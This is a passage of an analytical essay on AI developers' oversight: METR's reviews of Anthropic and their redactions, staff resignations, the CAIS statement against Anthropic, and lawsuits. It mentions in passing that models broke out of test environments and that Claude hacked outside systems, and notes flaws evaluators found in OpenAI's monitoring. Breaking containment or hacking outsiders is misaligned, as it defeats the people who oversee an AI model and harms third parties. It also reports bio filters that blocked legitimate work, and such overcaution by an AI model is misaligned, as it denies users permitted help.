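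Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after feedback from the company, mostly to wording, and did not change its conclusions.

The 5 November report came from a much bigger project, separate from the October agreement. From 12 August to 29 October, four METR researchers investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They saw data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and they interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI itself, though they were very unsure of that figure.

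METR also explained why the estimate might be wrong. The benchmark index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate real progress, and the earlier period might have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to Slack polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contained the criticism. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It also said that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.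 The criticism came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell its shares to the public.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this more on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress than on what it had observed from current models. METR may have hastened this announcement, but Anthropic was already planning to publish its own analysis.

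### What readers did not get to see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the November report. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say that redactions had occurred, but it could not show readers its reasons for those conclusions. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret some of the redacted evidence.

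Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse. This argument is serious, but a company could make it about nearly any evidence of rapid progress, and readers cannot judge whether it applied to each deleted passage.

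METR wrote the October report under terms that let Anthropic veto any of the content, but Anthropic cut nothing. For the November report, METR had far more access and could disclose that redactions had happened, but the redactions removed most of its best evidence. Formal rights probably mattered less than how valuable the material was to competitors. If so, deeper access will often produce reports that outsiders find harder to check.

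Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had anticipated part of this problem in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argued that it was too soon to talk about "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Without such methods, an evaluator's conclusion rests largely on judgement, and other people need the evidence to argue with it.

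A comparison with OpenAI shows more clearly what evaluators give up for access. OpenAI published research on its own pace of progress in November and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says this research included richer data than METR's report on Anthropic. Readers could therefore check OpenAI's account of itself more easily than an independent evaluator's account of Anthropic. But OpenAI chose what to measure and release, while METR at least chose its own conclusions.

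### Criticism that never appears

METR's reports show that a developer will tolerate some harsh criticism from an evaluator it gives access to, but we can't tell from them how much criticism was left out.

METR has been more candid about this than most evaluators. It has disclosed that it left some unflattering claims out of its spring 2026 assessment and set a high bar for contesting the redactions that companies wanted. The exercise also had an option to exit silently, so a break between METR and a company could have stayed private. These terms may have been sensible, since a small nonprofit that fought over every sentence would finish very few reports. But readers know about METR's restraint only because it chose to describe it.

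Evaluators sometimes cannot disclose that a developer has restricted what they publish. After METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact that summary, and the groups could not independently disclose the redactions. The groups said they expected more transparency in future.

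Refusals are even harder to count, because there is usually no report when a developer turns an evaluator away. Developers also choose who carries out these reviews, so we can observe the behaviour only of evaluators they found acceptable.

Employees may hold back too. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. He did not judge whether the dismissals were justified, but thought they could discourage other staff from speaking to assessors. All three considered the terms of the new programme unacceptable. Even with an excellent contract, an evaluator can learn little if the people it interviews are worried about their jobs.

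However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have punished METR for its critical findings. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than a month after the flaws in its monitoring became public. Anthropic had given METR its highest tier of access after METR found fault with its February risk report. But METR is the best-known evaluator and dropping it would be embarrassing, so a newer group might not have the same protection.

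### Money, job offers and friends

Evaluators try to deal with such pressures through rules on independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions fairly well, and none of its employees held equity in Anthropic at the time of the November assessment. Its operational independence is less clear, because it cannot carry out these assessments unless the companies cooperate.

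Jobs can create a subtler conflict of interest than grants. During the November project, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined it. METR disclosed this and said that its updated conflict-of-interest policy would now require anyone in that position to step aside. The rule is a good one, but it applies only after an offer arrives, and a researcher who hopes for an offer next year has a similar reason to be agreeable without having anything to disclose.

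The hope is quite realistic. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim described developers hiring economists and philosophers who might otherwise have criticised them from outside. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in those fields. Access may be even more tempting than the money, because many people who want to understand the most advanced AI believe they have to work where it is built.

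METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges praised its candour but compared METR unfavourably with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges thought METR might have to stop assessing Anthropic altogether under similar rules. The comparison is fair, but few people have the expertise to examine the most advanced models, and many of them have worked or lived together. Strict rules would leave very few evaluators for a while.

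Gyges went further and concluded that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR cannot order Anthropic to fix its monitoring or delay a model, so Gyges is right if a check means being able to stop the company. But less than two months later, METR told the public that a company had understated something important, and the conclusion is too strong if that counts as a check.

We can't infer from METR's policy of refusing payment how commercial assessors would behave. Accenture, a consultancy, is also working with Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, another commercial assessor, for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down. That refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but thezvi thought Goodfire's assessment looked much like contract work.

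Evaluators are freer to express opinions than one might expect. Cotra said publicly that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and has warned that AI systems might soon be able to overpower human civilisation. But Cotra often speaks in a personal capacity. METR's institutional criticism concerns particular claims and the evidence for them, and its demands are also mostly about evidence. In October it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, organised a statement in November that condemned Anthropic as a company.

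### If the law required access

All of these arrangements leave the developer in control of access. Anthropic likens its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, developers pledged to work with independent evaluators, but a pledge leaves them considerable room to decide what that means. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its rather narrow pilots.

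A legal right of access would take away a developer's simplest way to punish a critic, which is to withdraw access. Evaluators could also have less need to restrain themselves, because they would not have to consider whether an unflattering paragraph was worth losing access for a year. Governments already have some leverage of this kind. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, according to Hashim. That month, Google also called for government-supervised audits of the most advanced models.

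The Illinois audit law lets developers choose their auditors, so a company could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors or doing the audits itself, if it could hire enough people who understood the models.

Legally required access might also be shallower. A company that grants access voluntarily can let staff talk freely and explain confusing charts, while a company under compulsion might hand over only what the statute lists, through its lawyers. METR's November assessment relied on interviews and on data that Anthropic had analysed for its own purposes, and a legislator might not have known to ask for either. Compulsion would not necessarily make evidence public either. Bank examiners, for example, report mainly to the regulator, and much of what they find stays confidential.

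If an evaluator had a secure right of access, it could sue the developers it examines without fear of losing that access, but it would still have a reason not to sue, because it would want to look impartial. Nobody would trust an accountant to audit a company that the accountant was suing. This reason applies only to organisations whose work depends on being impartial.

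## Does working with developers restrain them or give them cover?

Evaluators cooperate with developers mainly to get information. Other people in AI safety take jobs at a developer, advise its staff or speak well of it in public because they think this will make it behave better. Their critics think this help mostly makes a dangerous business look respectable. Much of the recent argument has been about Anthropic, because no other developer has built so much of its reputation on safety.

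### What each side claims

The case for cooperation combines several claims, each of which could be true without the others. One is that employees who worry about safety hear about plans early, know which tests the company rushed, and can object before a decision is final, while outsiders usually find out afterwards.

Another claim is that a careful company can set an example. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this the "race to the top": if one company shows that it can build AI responsibly, the whole industry will have to meet a higher standard. Amodei believes this works far better when the careful company is also at the frontier, which is why Anthropic builds such powerful models.

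The last claim is that attacking the most careful developer helps the least careful one. Scott Alexander raised this objection to shaming campaigns. Customers and researchers who leave a careful company may also go to a less careful rival.

Opponents of working with developers first object that the safety field gives a developer the talented researchers and good reputation it needs. They often call the result safetywashing, which means using safety work or safety language to make a developer look more responsible than it is. This doesn't require anyone to lie. In a debate quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried, but thought this made things worse: "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, on the other side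 of the debate, considered Anthropic well placed to handle the safety problem, but would still have preferred that nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

Opponents also expect companies to break voluntary promises when keeping them would mean falling behind competitors. And they argue that a company has little reason to listen to a researcher who will keep working there, or a nonprofit that will keep praising it, whatever it does. This conflicts less than it seems to with the claim about insiders, since employees have influence partly because they could leave.

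### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. Other leading developers then wrote similar policies, so the race to the top seems to have worked at first. But the policies were voluntary, and Anthropic has loosened its own more than once.

An early change was to the policy's safety levels. Anthropic had promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the definition was incomplete. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that it had set capability thresholds for the fourth level. But the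 original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was nearing a threshold, and the new policy had no detailed ones.

Anthropic made a much more serious change in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safety measures, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* recounts. The company reasoned that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She had never thought highly of the policy, which in her view focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current products.

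Anthropic's reasoning is coherent. If only one company is careful, it bears all the disadvantages of caution and may prevent very little. But this was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The main difference by 2026 was probably that the company was closer to having to keep it. Researchers who had joined Anthropic or recommended it to others because of the pledge had no obvious way to enforce it.

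A defender could say that withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it in an emergency. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it does not answer the critics' prediction that competition would erode such promises.

Developers sometimes pause work without having promised to. An OpenAI spokesperson said in September 2026 that the company had recently paused training its most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some evaluations that summer, after their models broke out of test environments. So a developer can slow down while its rivals keep going, at least briefly. But these pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and each company set its own terms.

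### The draft federal bill

If competition makes it too hard for a company to pause alone, it should want a law that binds everyone. Anthropic says it wants one. In autumn 2026, journalists obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices. The draft was a variation on the FRONTIER Act, an existing proposal in Congress. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than that proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden much of state law.

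Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, publicly defended it. Mowshowitz went through his defence point by point, and the table lists their main disagreements.

| Issue | Cimino's defence | Mowshowitz's objection |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Any override should be narrow. Anthropic would make it clearer that states keep a role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. | The federal standard on offer was too weak to justify the trade. |
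| Blocking a dangerous model | The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to act quickly, and the court would guard against abuse. | The government should stop the model first and argue in court later, because some mistakes are permanent. |
| Thresholds for severe harm | They came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them. | At 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, they were too high to cover the Hugging Face breach. |
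| Lessons from the summer's incidents | A court could halt a model's use inside the company, and developers would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. | The power over internal use was a big improvement, but the draft was still weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. |

Cimino conceded quite a lot, saying that Anthropic would revise the language on state law and was still working on how to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. It would also explore ways for the government to adjust the pace of the whole industry. Cimino said some of these ideas were too new to have been drafted as legal text.

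Mowshowitz thought Cimino had missed the central problem, which was that Anthropic offered Congress a compromise just as the politics were moving towards strong rules. Meta had recently taken back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its AI campaign for the midterm elections. A company that wanted the strictest possible law might have waited for the new Congress.

The episode is fairly good evidence that outside pressure works. Anthropic had been discussing the text privately, and it promised these changes publicly after a leak and a weekend of complaints. Staff who cared about safety may have improved the draft before anyone else saw it, but outsiders can't tell. The claim about insiders is generally hard to check, because insiders often succeed by preventing things from happening.

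### Calvin's grievances and Amodei's answer

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a safety advocacy group, was unhappy with Anthropic's response over the bill and asked what sort of company it really was. Calvin listed nine grievances, and Amodei replied at length. They fall into these groups:

- **Speed.** Anthropic had a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and very large internal spending on speeding up AI research. Claude, its AI model, now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei answered that all this was ordinary business and predated the recent call by AI workers, himself included, for ways to slow the frontier.
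- **Commitments.** Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. It had also been the first developer to write a second, weaker safety framework, which contained no binding rules on models used only inside the company. Amodei said that the company needed the flexibility.
- **Politics.** Anthropic had told Congress that a misconfiguration, and not misaligned goals, best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and later walked the letter back. It had commented that "you can't do safety from second place". And it had circulated the draft bill. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled these matters better.

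Amodei then gave his own list of things Anthropic had done in the past year that made AI safer and lost the company money or political goodwill. It had supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular, and Amodei said it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, it let a limited set of partners use them to strengthen their defences. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

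Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were so strict that they blocked legitimate work, and biologists joked about them. The company also refused to sell to firms controlled from China and supported export controls on chips, which annoyed partners it depended on. In June, Amodei publicly called for giving the government the power to block model releases. In February, Anthropic clashed with the US Department of War, which Amodei considered a serious risk to the company's future.

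Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions were costly and did not think any of them was a "nefarious scheme", though he suspected that other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The decisions are good evidence that people who care about safety can change what a company does, at least when one of them is the chief executive. A company that used safety purely as a brand would be unlikely to have delayed its best product by four months.

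However, the two lists are mostly about different things. Calvin's most worrying items concern how fast Anthropic is automating AI research, while Amodei's concern misuse, national security and public policy. Delaying Mythos held back a release, but nothing on Amodei's list slowed work on the next model. It would be reasonable for someone who mainly fears bioweapons to find Amodei's list more persuasive, and for someone who mainly fears losing control of self-improving AI to prefer Calvin's.

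Amodei's reply also contains some awkward evidence about the race to the top. He says competitors sometimes win customers by advertising that their models are more permissive about biology. He believes Anthropic is still the only frontier developer to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies. In these cases Anthropic's rivals declined to follow its example, or even profited from it. The original scaling policy spread more widely, perhaps because developers gave up less by copying it. Developers that copy Anthropic can also copy its weaker framework and its decision to drop the pause.

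Amodei welcomed the criticism. He wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism nearly every day, and he praised Calvin's investigative work. So an advocate outside the company, with no access to lose, got its chief executive to answer in detail and admit some mistakes. In December Amodei published another essay on pacing the frontier. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, describes it as a five-part plan for legislation along with steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

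### Should safety-minded staff stay?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI for three years, then spent a few months at Anthropic. His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to WSVN's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

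Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Fortune, 2026). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well, but City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported him saying that they were racing because they "believe no one else will act responsibly". eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* noted that he did not think Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety. He feared that competition would eventually push a careful company to accept greater risks.

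If Coxon is right, the claim about insiders is harder to defend. Anthropic already employed many people who took the danger seriously, including its leaders. One more worried employee would not change the pressure from OpenAI, Google and China.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes the policy as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had removed the policy's commitment to pause unilaterally.

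Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that his personal estimate of the risk of human extinction within a decade was above 10%, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). He thought the company was doing what it could but saw no clear sign that it would solve the alignment problem. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* adds that he considered today's models low risk but worried about much more capable successors.

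Anthropic let Hubinger, a senior researcher, say this in public, so its safety team is not there only for appearances. His warning was also more credible because he still worked there and could see the work. But his candour doesn't show that he could slow the company down. His statement could give a reader reason both to trust Anthropic's honesty and to want the company stopped.

Coxon's resignation drew a surge of public interest, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, and that interest grew when the chief executives of several developers called for a slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. The Los Angeles Times reported that the companies also used the episode to advertise their own safety efforts shortly before they hoped to sell shares. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction had again displaced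 discussion of harms that already exist, such as the military use of AI.

Coxon suggested that other researchers take "this moment to call for different conditions" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), rather than telling them all to quit. This is an argument for employees to use their bargaining power. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published a month later on 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio went further and urged safety-minded staff to leave.

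When an employee resigns, the developer loses a skilled worker, perhaps some of its reputation, and someone who might have objected to a bad decision. If it can quickly hire an equally skilled person who worries less, losing the worker's skills hardly matters, and the main effect is that there is one less person to object. A resignation that is widely noticed or made by many people together is therefore much more powerful than a quiet one. Employees could also threaten to leave unless the company meets a particular demand, which would give it a reason to change before it lost them.

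This threat may be getting weaker. Belfield attributed the success of earlier protests by technology workers partly to the scarcity of AI talent. By September 2026, according to Mint, Claude accounted for more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions. People still direct much of the research, and the best of them remain very hard to replace. But if AI systems take over more of that work, employees who wait two years to walk out might have much less leverage than they have today.

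By November Coxon had little faith in either technical work or persuasion from within. At a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters calling for a ban on self-improving models, he told AFP that AI was "a political problem now, not a technical problem" (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). He still owned OpenAI shares, which he had called "blood money" ten days earlier. After some ridicule, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, so even the person behind the field's most famous resignation may end up funding safety work with a developer's money.

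### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In the preamble, CAIS says that Anthropic and its rivals are all racing towards superintelligence. It says it singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends.

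The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though the company warns that such AI "could concentrate power and escape human control". They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

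CAIS supported this with three charges, which Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarises. They are not equally strong.

The best-supported charge is that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while selling it to investors as an advantage. In June, Anthropic had said that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement, and had urged a global pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Yet its filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told The National that Anthropic's leaders warned of extinction in public but were "pedal to the metal" in private. The filing is a public document, though, so the contrast is between what Anthropic tells two audiences.

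The charge about the dropped pause is accurate, but "quietly" is a little unfair because Anthropic published the revised policy in February and journalists covered it at the time. The word better describes the 2025 change to the safety levels.

The third charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, is the most disputed. CAIS cited bills in California and New York. Amodei had already written that Anthropic pushed for a stronger version of California's SB 53 and was not the one holding it back. Both accounts could be true of different bills or clauses, and lobbying is hard for outsiders to check.

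Anthropic could answer the whole statement by saying that it would like everyone to slow down but cannot make them. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, addressed this defence the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He was unsure whether it could be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely, but he was confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances. On this view, Anthropic's costly decisions count for something, and the question is whether a company that believed its own warnings would have done much more.

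### Who signed and who did not

The first list had more than 80 names, and CAIS counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed.

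Some of the signatories agree on almost nothing else. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of people who want AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it that way. According to *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026), Verdon complained that Anthropic might use regulation to impose safety requirements on everyone else. Dellinger also questioned the signature of Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Elon Musk's company xAI but had left to invest in AI safety research. The statement's title borrows an insult that Musk likes to use against Anthropic.

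This breadth made the statement newsworthy but also makes it harder to interpret. A legislator could read it as a demand that Anthropic be more careful or as a warning against the rules Anthropic supports. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. The statement's phrase about self-serving regulation sounds similar. The worry about helping the least careful developers is reasonable in this case.

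How much this matters depends on how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic is on safety. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI got a C. Both got a D+ for existential safety. If these grades are roughly right, the world would lose only a little safety if OpenAI gained at Anthropic's expense. The statement also had no obvious effect on the share sale. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in this way. Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth $1.3 trillion, down from $1.5 trillion, but AI shares had been falling for weeks.

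People declined to sign for different reasons. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for openly available models, agreed that Anthropic was seeking power but found the statement "too strong for my taste". Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, wrote that numerous AI safety groups had agreed with the statement in private but "felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding". He concluded that Anthropic had almost captured the organisations that were supposed to hold it accountable.

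Hendrycks had an interest in explaining the refusals this way, and he did not name the groups, some of which may have given him a polite excuse. But the fear is plausible. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose money has supported much of the field, both invested in Anthropic, and the share sale made many of its employees rich enough to become large donors.

The first list fits his account fairly well. It included nobody identified as working for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, Redwood Research or SecureBio, which all test developers' systems or work closely with developers. But some of their staff may have disagreed with the statement, and perhaps nobody asked them. Evaluators also had a reputation for impartiality to protect.

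CAIS was in a freer position. It does not appear to rely on privileged access to Anthropic's models the way METR does. It is a research organisation with a substantial advocacy side, which describes its work as research, field-building and advocacy and runs a computing cluster. In 2023 it organised the one-sentence warning about extinction that both Amodei and Altman signed. Three years later it used the same method, a very short text with a long list of eminent names, against one of those two signatories.

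It is therefore hard to argue that the field has a general rule against research organisations denouncing a developer. Soares's institute does research too, as does the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, whose executive director signed. If Hendrycks is right, the groups that refused were not strictly following a rule, because they thought the denunciation was justified but feared the consequences for themselves. Katja Grace wanted people to admit to this kind of prudence, and it could weaken quickly if the groups' funding came from elsewhere.

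There are small signs that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was slightly cautious about its role. On the day of publication, its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that CAIS had "joined" a coalition, and Hendrycks's name came last on the list. Six days later, CAIS wrote in its newsletter that it had led the effort.

One of the signatories, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, runs CeSIA, the French group that works mostly through private memos and depends on the trust of officials. He evidently thought he could keep that trust while publicly condemning Anthropic.

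## Could lawsuits reduce the risk from advanced AI?

In 2023 some people who feared advanced AI began to debate online whether to fund other people's lawsuits against developers. One proposed a charity that would give legal help to victims of AI, much as the Electronic Frontier Foundation does in cases about internet freedom. Another drafted a plan to support writers, artists and other creators who believed that developers had trained models on their work without permission. Both would have welcomed it if the lawsuits forced developers to slow down, but the plaintiffs would sue over fairly ordinary wrongs, so nobody would have to persuade a judge that AI might kill everyone.

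### The case for suing

Supporters mainly argued that the laws they needed already existed. New rules for AI might take years, while copyright, privacy, employment and product safety law applied immediately, and American creators had already filed six class actions. Companies can also lobby legislators to weaken a bill, but once sued, they can do little except try to win. The organiser of the creators' plan admired the Sierra Club, an environmental group that sued one coal plant after another over any violation it could find while Congress was still debating climate policy.

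Lawsuits might also make AI a worse investment. A company that risks paying damages whenever its chatbot harms someone may release it more slowly, and investors may put their money elsewhere. The European Commission encouraged supporters by proposing a directive to make such cases easier to bring, but abandoned it in 2025.

Some supporters also hoped to gain allies. People worried about extinction and people worried about AI's present harms had been quarrelling, partly because funders gave much more to work on extinction, and paying for creators' lawsuits might help reconcile them. One supporter compared the situation to a fight over a new coal plant, which neighbours oppose because it will spoil their view and an environmental group opposes because of its carbon emissions. The supporter argued that the group would be foolish not to back the neighbours' lawsuit, even though moving the plant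 to the next valley would satisfy the neighbours without reducing emissions.

### Objections

The coal plant comparison also shows the problem with the plan. Moving the plant satisfies the neighbours, and paying royalties might satisfy the creators, but a developer that licenses every book it uses can still train a model that nobody can control. Opponents made much the same objection to environmental suits, since an AI system that runs on nuclear power is no less dangerous than one that runs on coal.

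Damages can also distort a company's idea of safety. Suppose a developer has to pay millions when its chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, but pays nothing when an unreleased model nearly escapes from a test environment. Its lawyers will want more work on preventing self-harm and say little about containment. That work is valuable, but the company might come to see it as most of safety.

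Courts usually award money after the harm, which is useless if nobody survives to sue. Even a survivable disaster could cost more than a developer owns, a limit that Askell and colleagues acknowledged. If one of Anthropic's models caused $100 trillion of damage, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year, the company, which is worth $1.3 trillion, could pay for at most 1.3% of it. A company that considered only its own finances would ignore the other 98.7%. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts could correct for this by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse, but judges would have to accept a rather new purpose for punitive damages.

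Other opponents worried about relationships with AI companies. One supported protests and even a government moratorium but opposed nuisance suits, arguing that they would convince sympathetic employees that safety advocates were acting in bad faith. The organiser of the creators' plan replied that advocates who are afraid to antagonise a company have no leverage over it.

Losing a case may do lasting damage, because a judgment for the developer can set a precedent that protects the whole industry. Even a strong case may help only the plaintiff, since most cases settle and the parties often keep the terms and the evidence secret.

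Lawsuits are also slow. An opponent who wanted a global moratorium offered to contribute to any case likely to finish within 6 to 12 months, but expected developers to prolong their appeals until the result no longer mattered. So far this has been a good prediction. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries and was still far from a decision in the trial court.

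Wilf-Townsend argues that delay affects who wins. Four technology companies planned to spend roughly Sweden's annual economic output on AI in 2026, and a judge will hesitate to issue a ruling that could wreck an industry of that size. This is a good reason to doubt that courts will restrain developers, but also to sue early. Delay can occasionally hurt the industry too, because a hospital that doesn't know who will pay for an AI system's mistakes may decide not to use one.

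### What the creators won

The best test of the creators' plan is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which three authors sued over pirated books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), an announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, called this probably the largest publicly reported recovery in American copyright litigation. The Rio Times reported that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

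The settlement seems to have done very little to slow Anthropic. According to Wilf-Townsend, the company was earning nearly $20 billion a year by the end of March 2026, so the settlement came to about four weeks' revenue. Judge William Alsup had also ruled narrowly. He held Anthropic liable for acquiring pirated copies but accepted that training a model on books could be lawful, so a developer can avoid the problem by buying the books.

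The authors' lawsuit first brought Anthropic's use of pirated libraries to public attention. Such disclosures may be the most useful result of litigation for people who mainly want to know what developers are doing.

A 2024 fundraising appeal relied heavily on this advantage. Its author asked the AI safety community to help someone who alleged that a leader of an AI developer had committed a crime against them. A law firm had agreed to work for a share of any damages, so donors would pay only for expenses such as expert witnesses, travel and, if necessary, bodyguards. The plaintiff promised 10% of any proceeds to AI safety and governance. According to the appeal, the case would expose structural problems in the industry's leadership and free the plaintiff to speak about what they had seen.

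The appeal did not identify the company or describe the alleged crime, so donors had to rely largely on the author's word. If the accusation was true, the plaintiff deserved help whatever the effect on AI. But the argument that the suit would make AI safer was weaker, because a court can punish a leader for a personal crime without examining how the company trains or tests its models.

### The suit of 12 November 2026

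The 2023 proposals were indirect, but in November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court to stop the development of more powerful AI, arguing that it was too dangerous.

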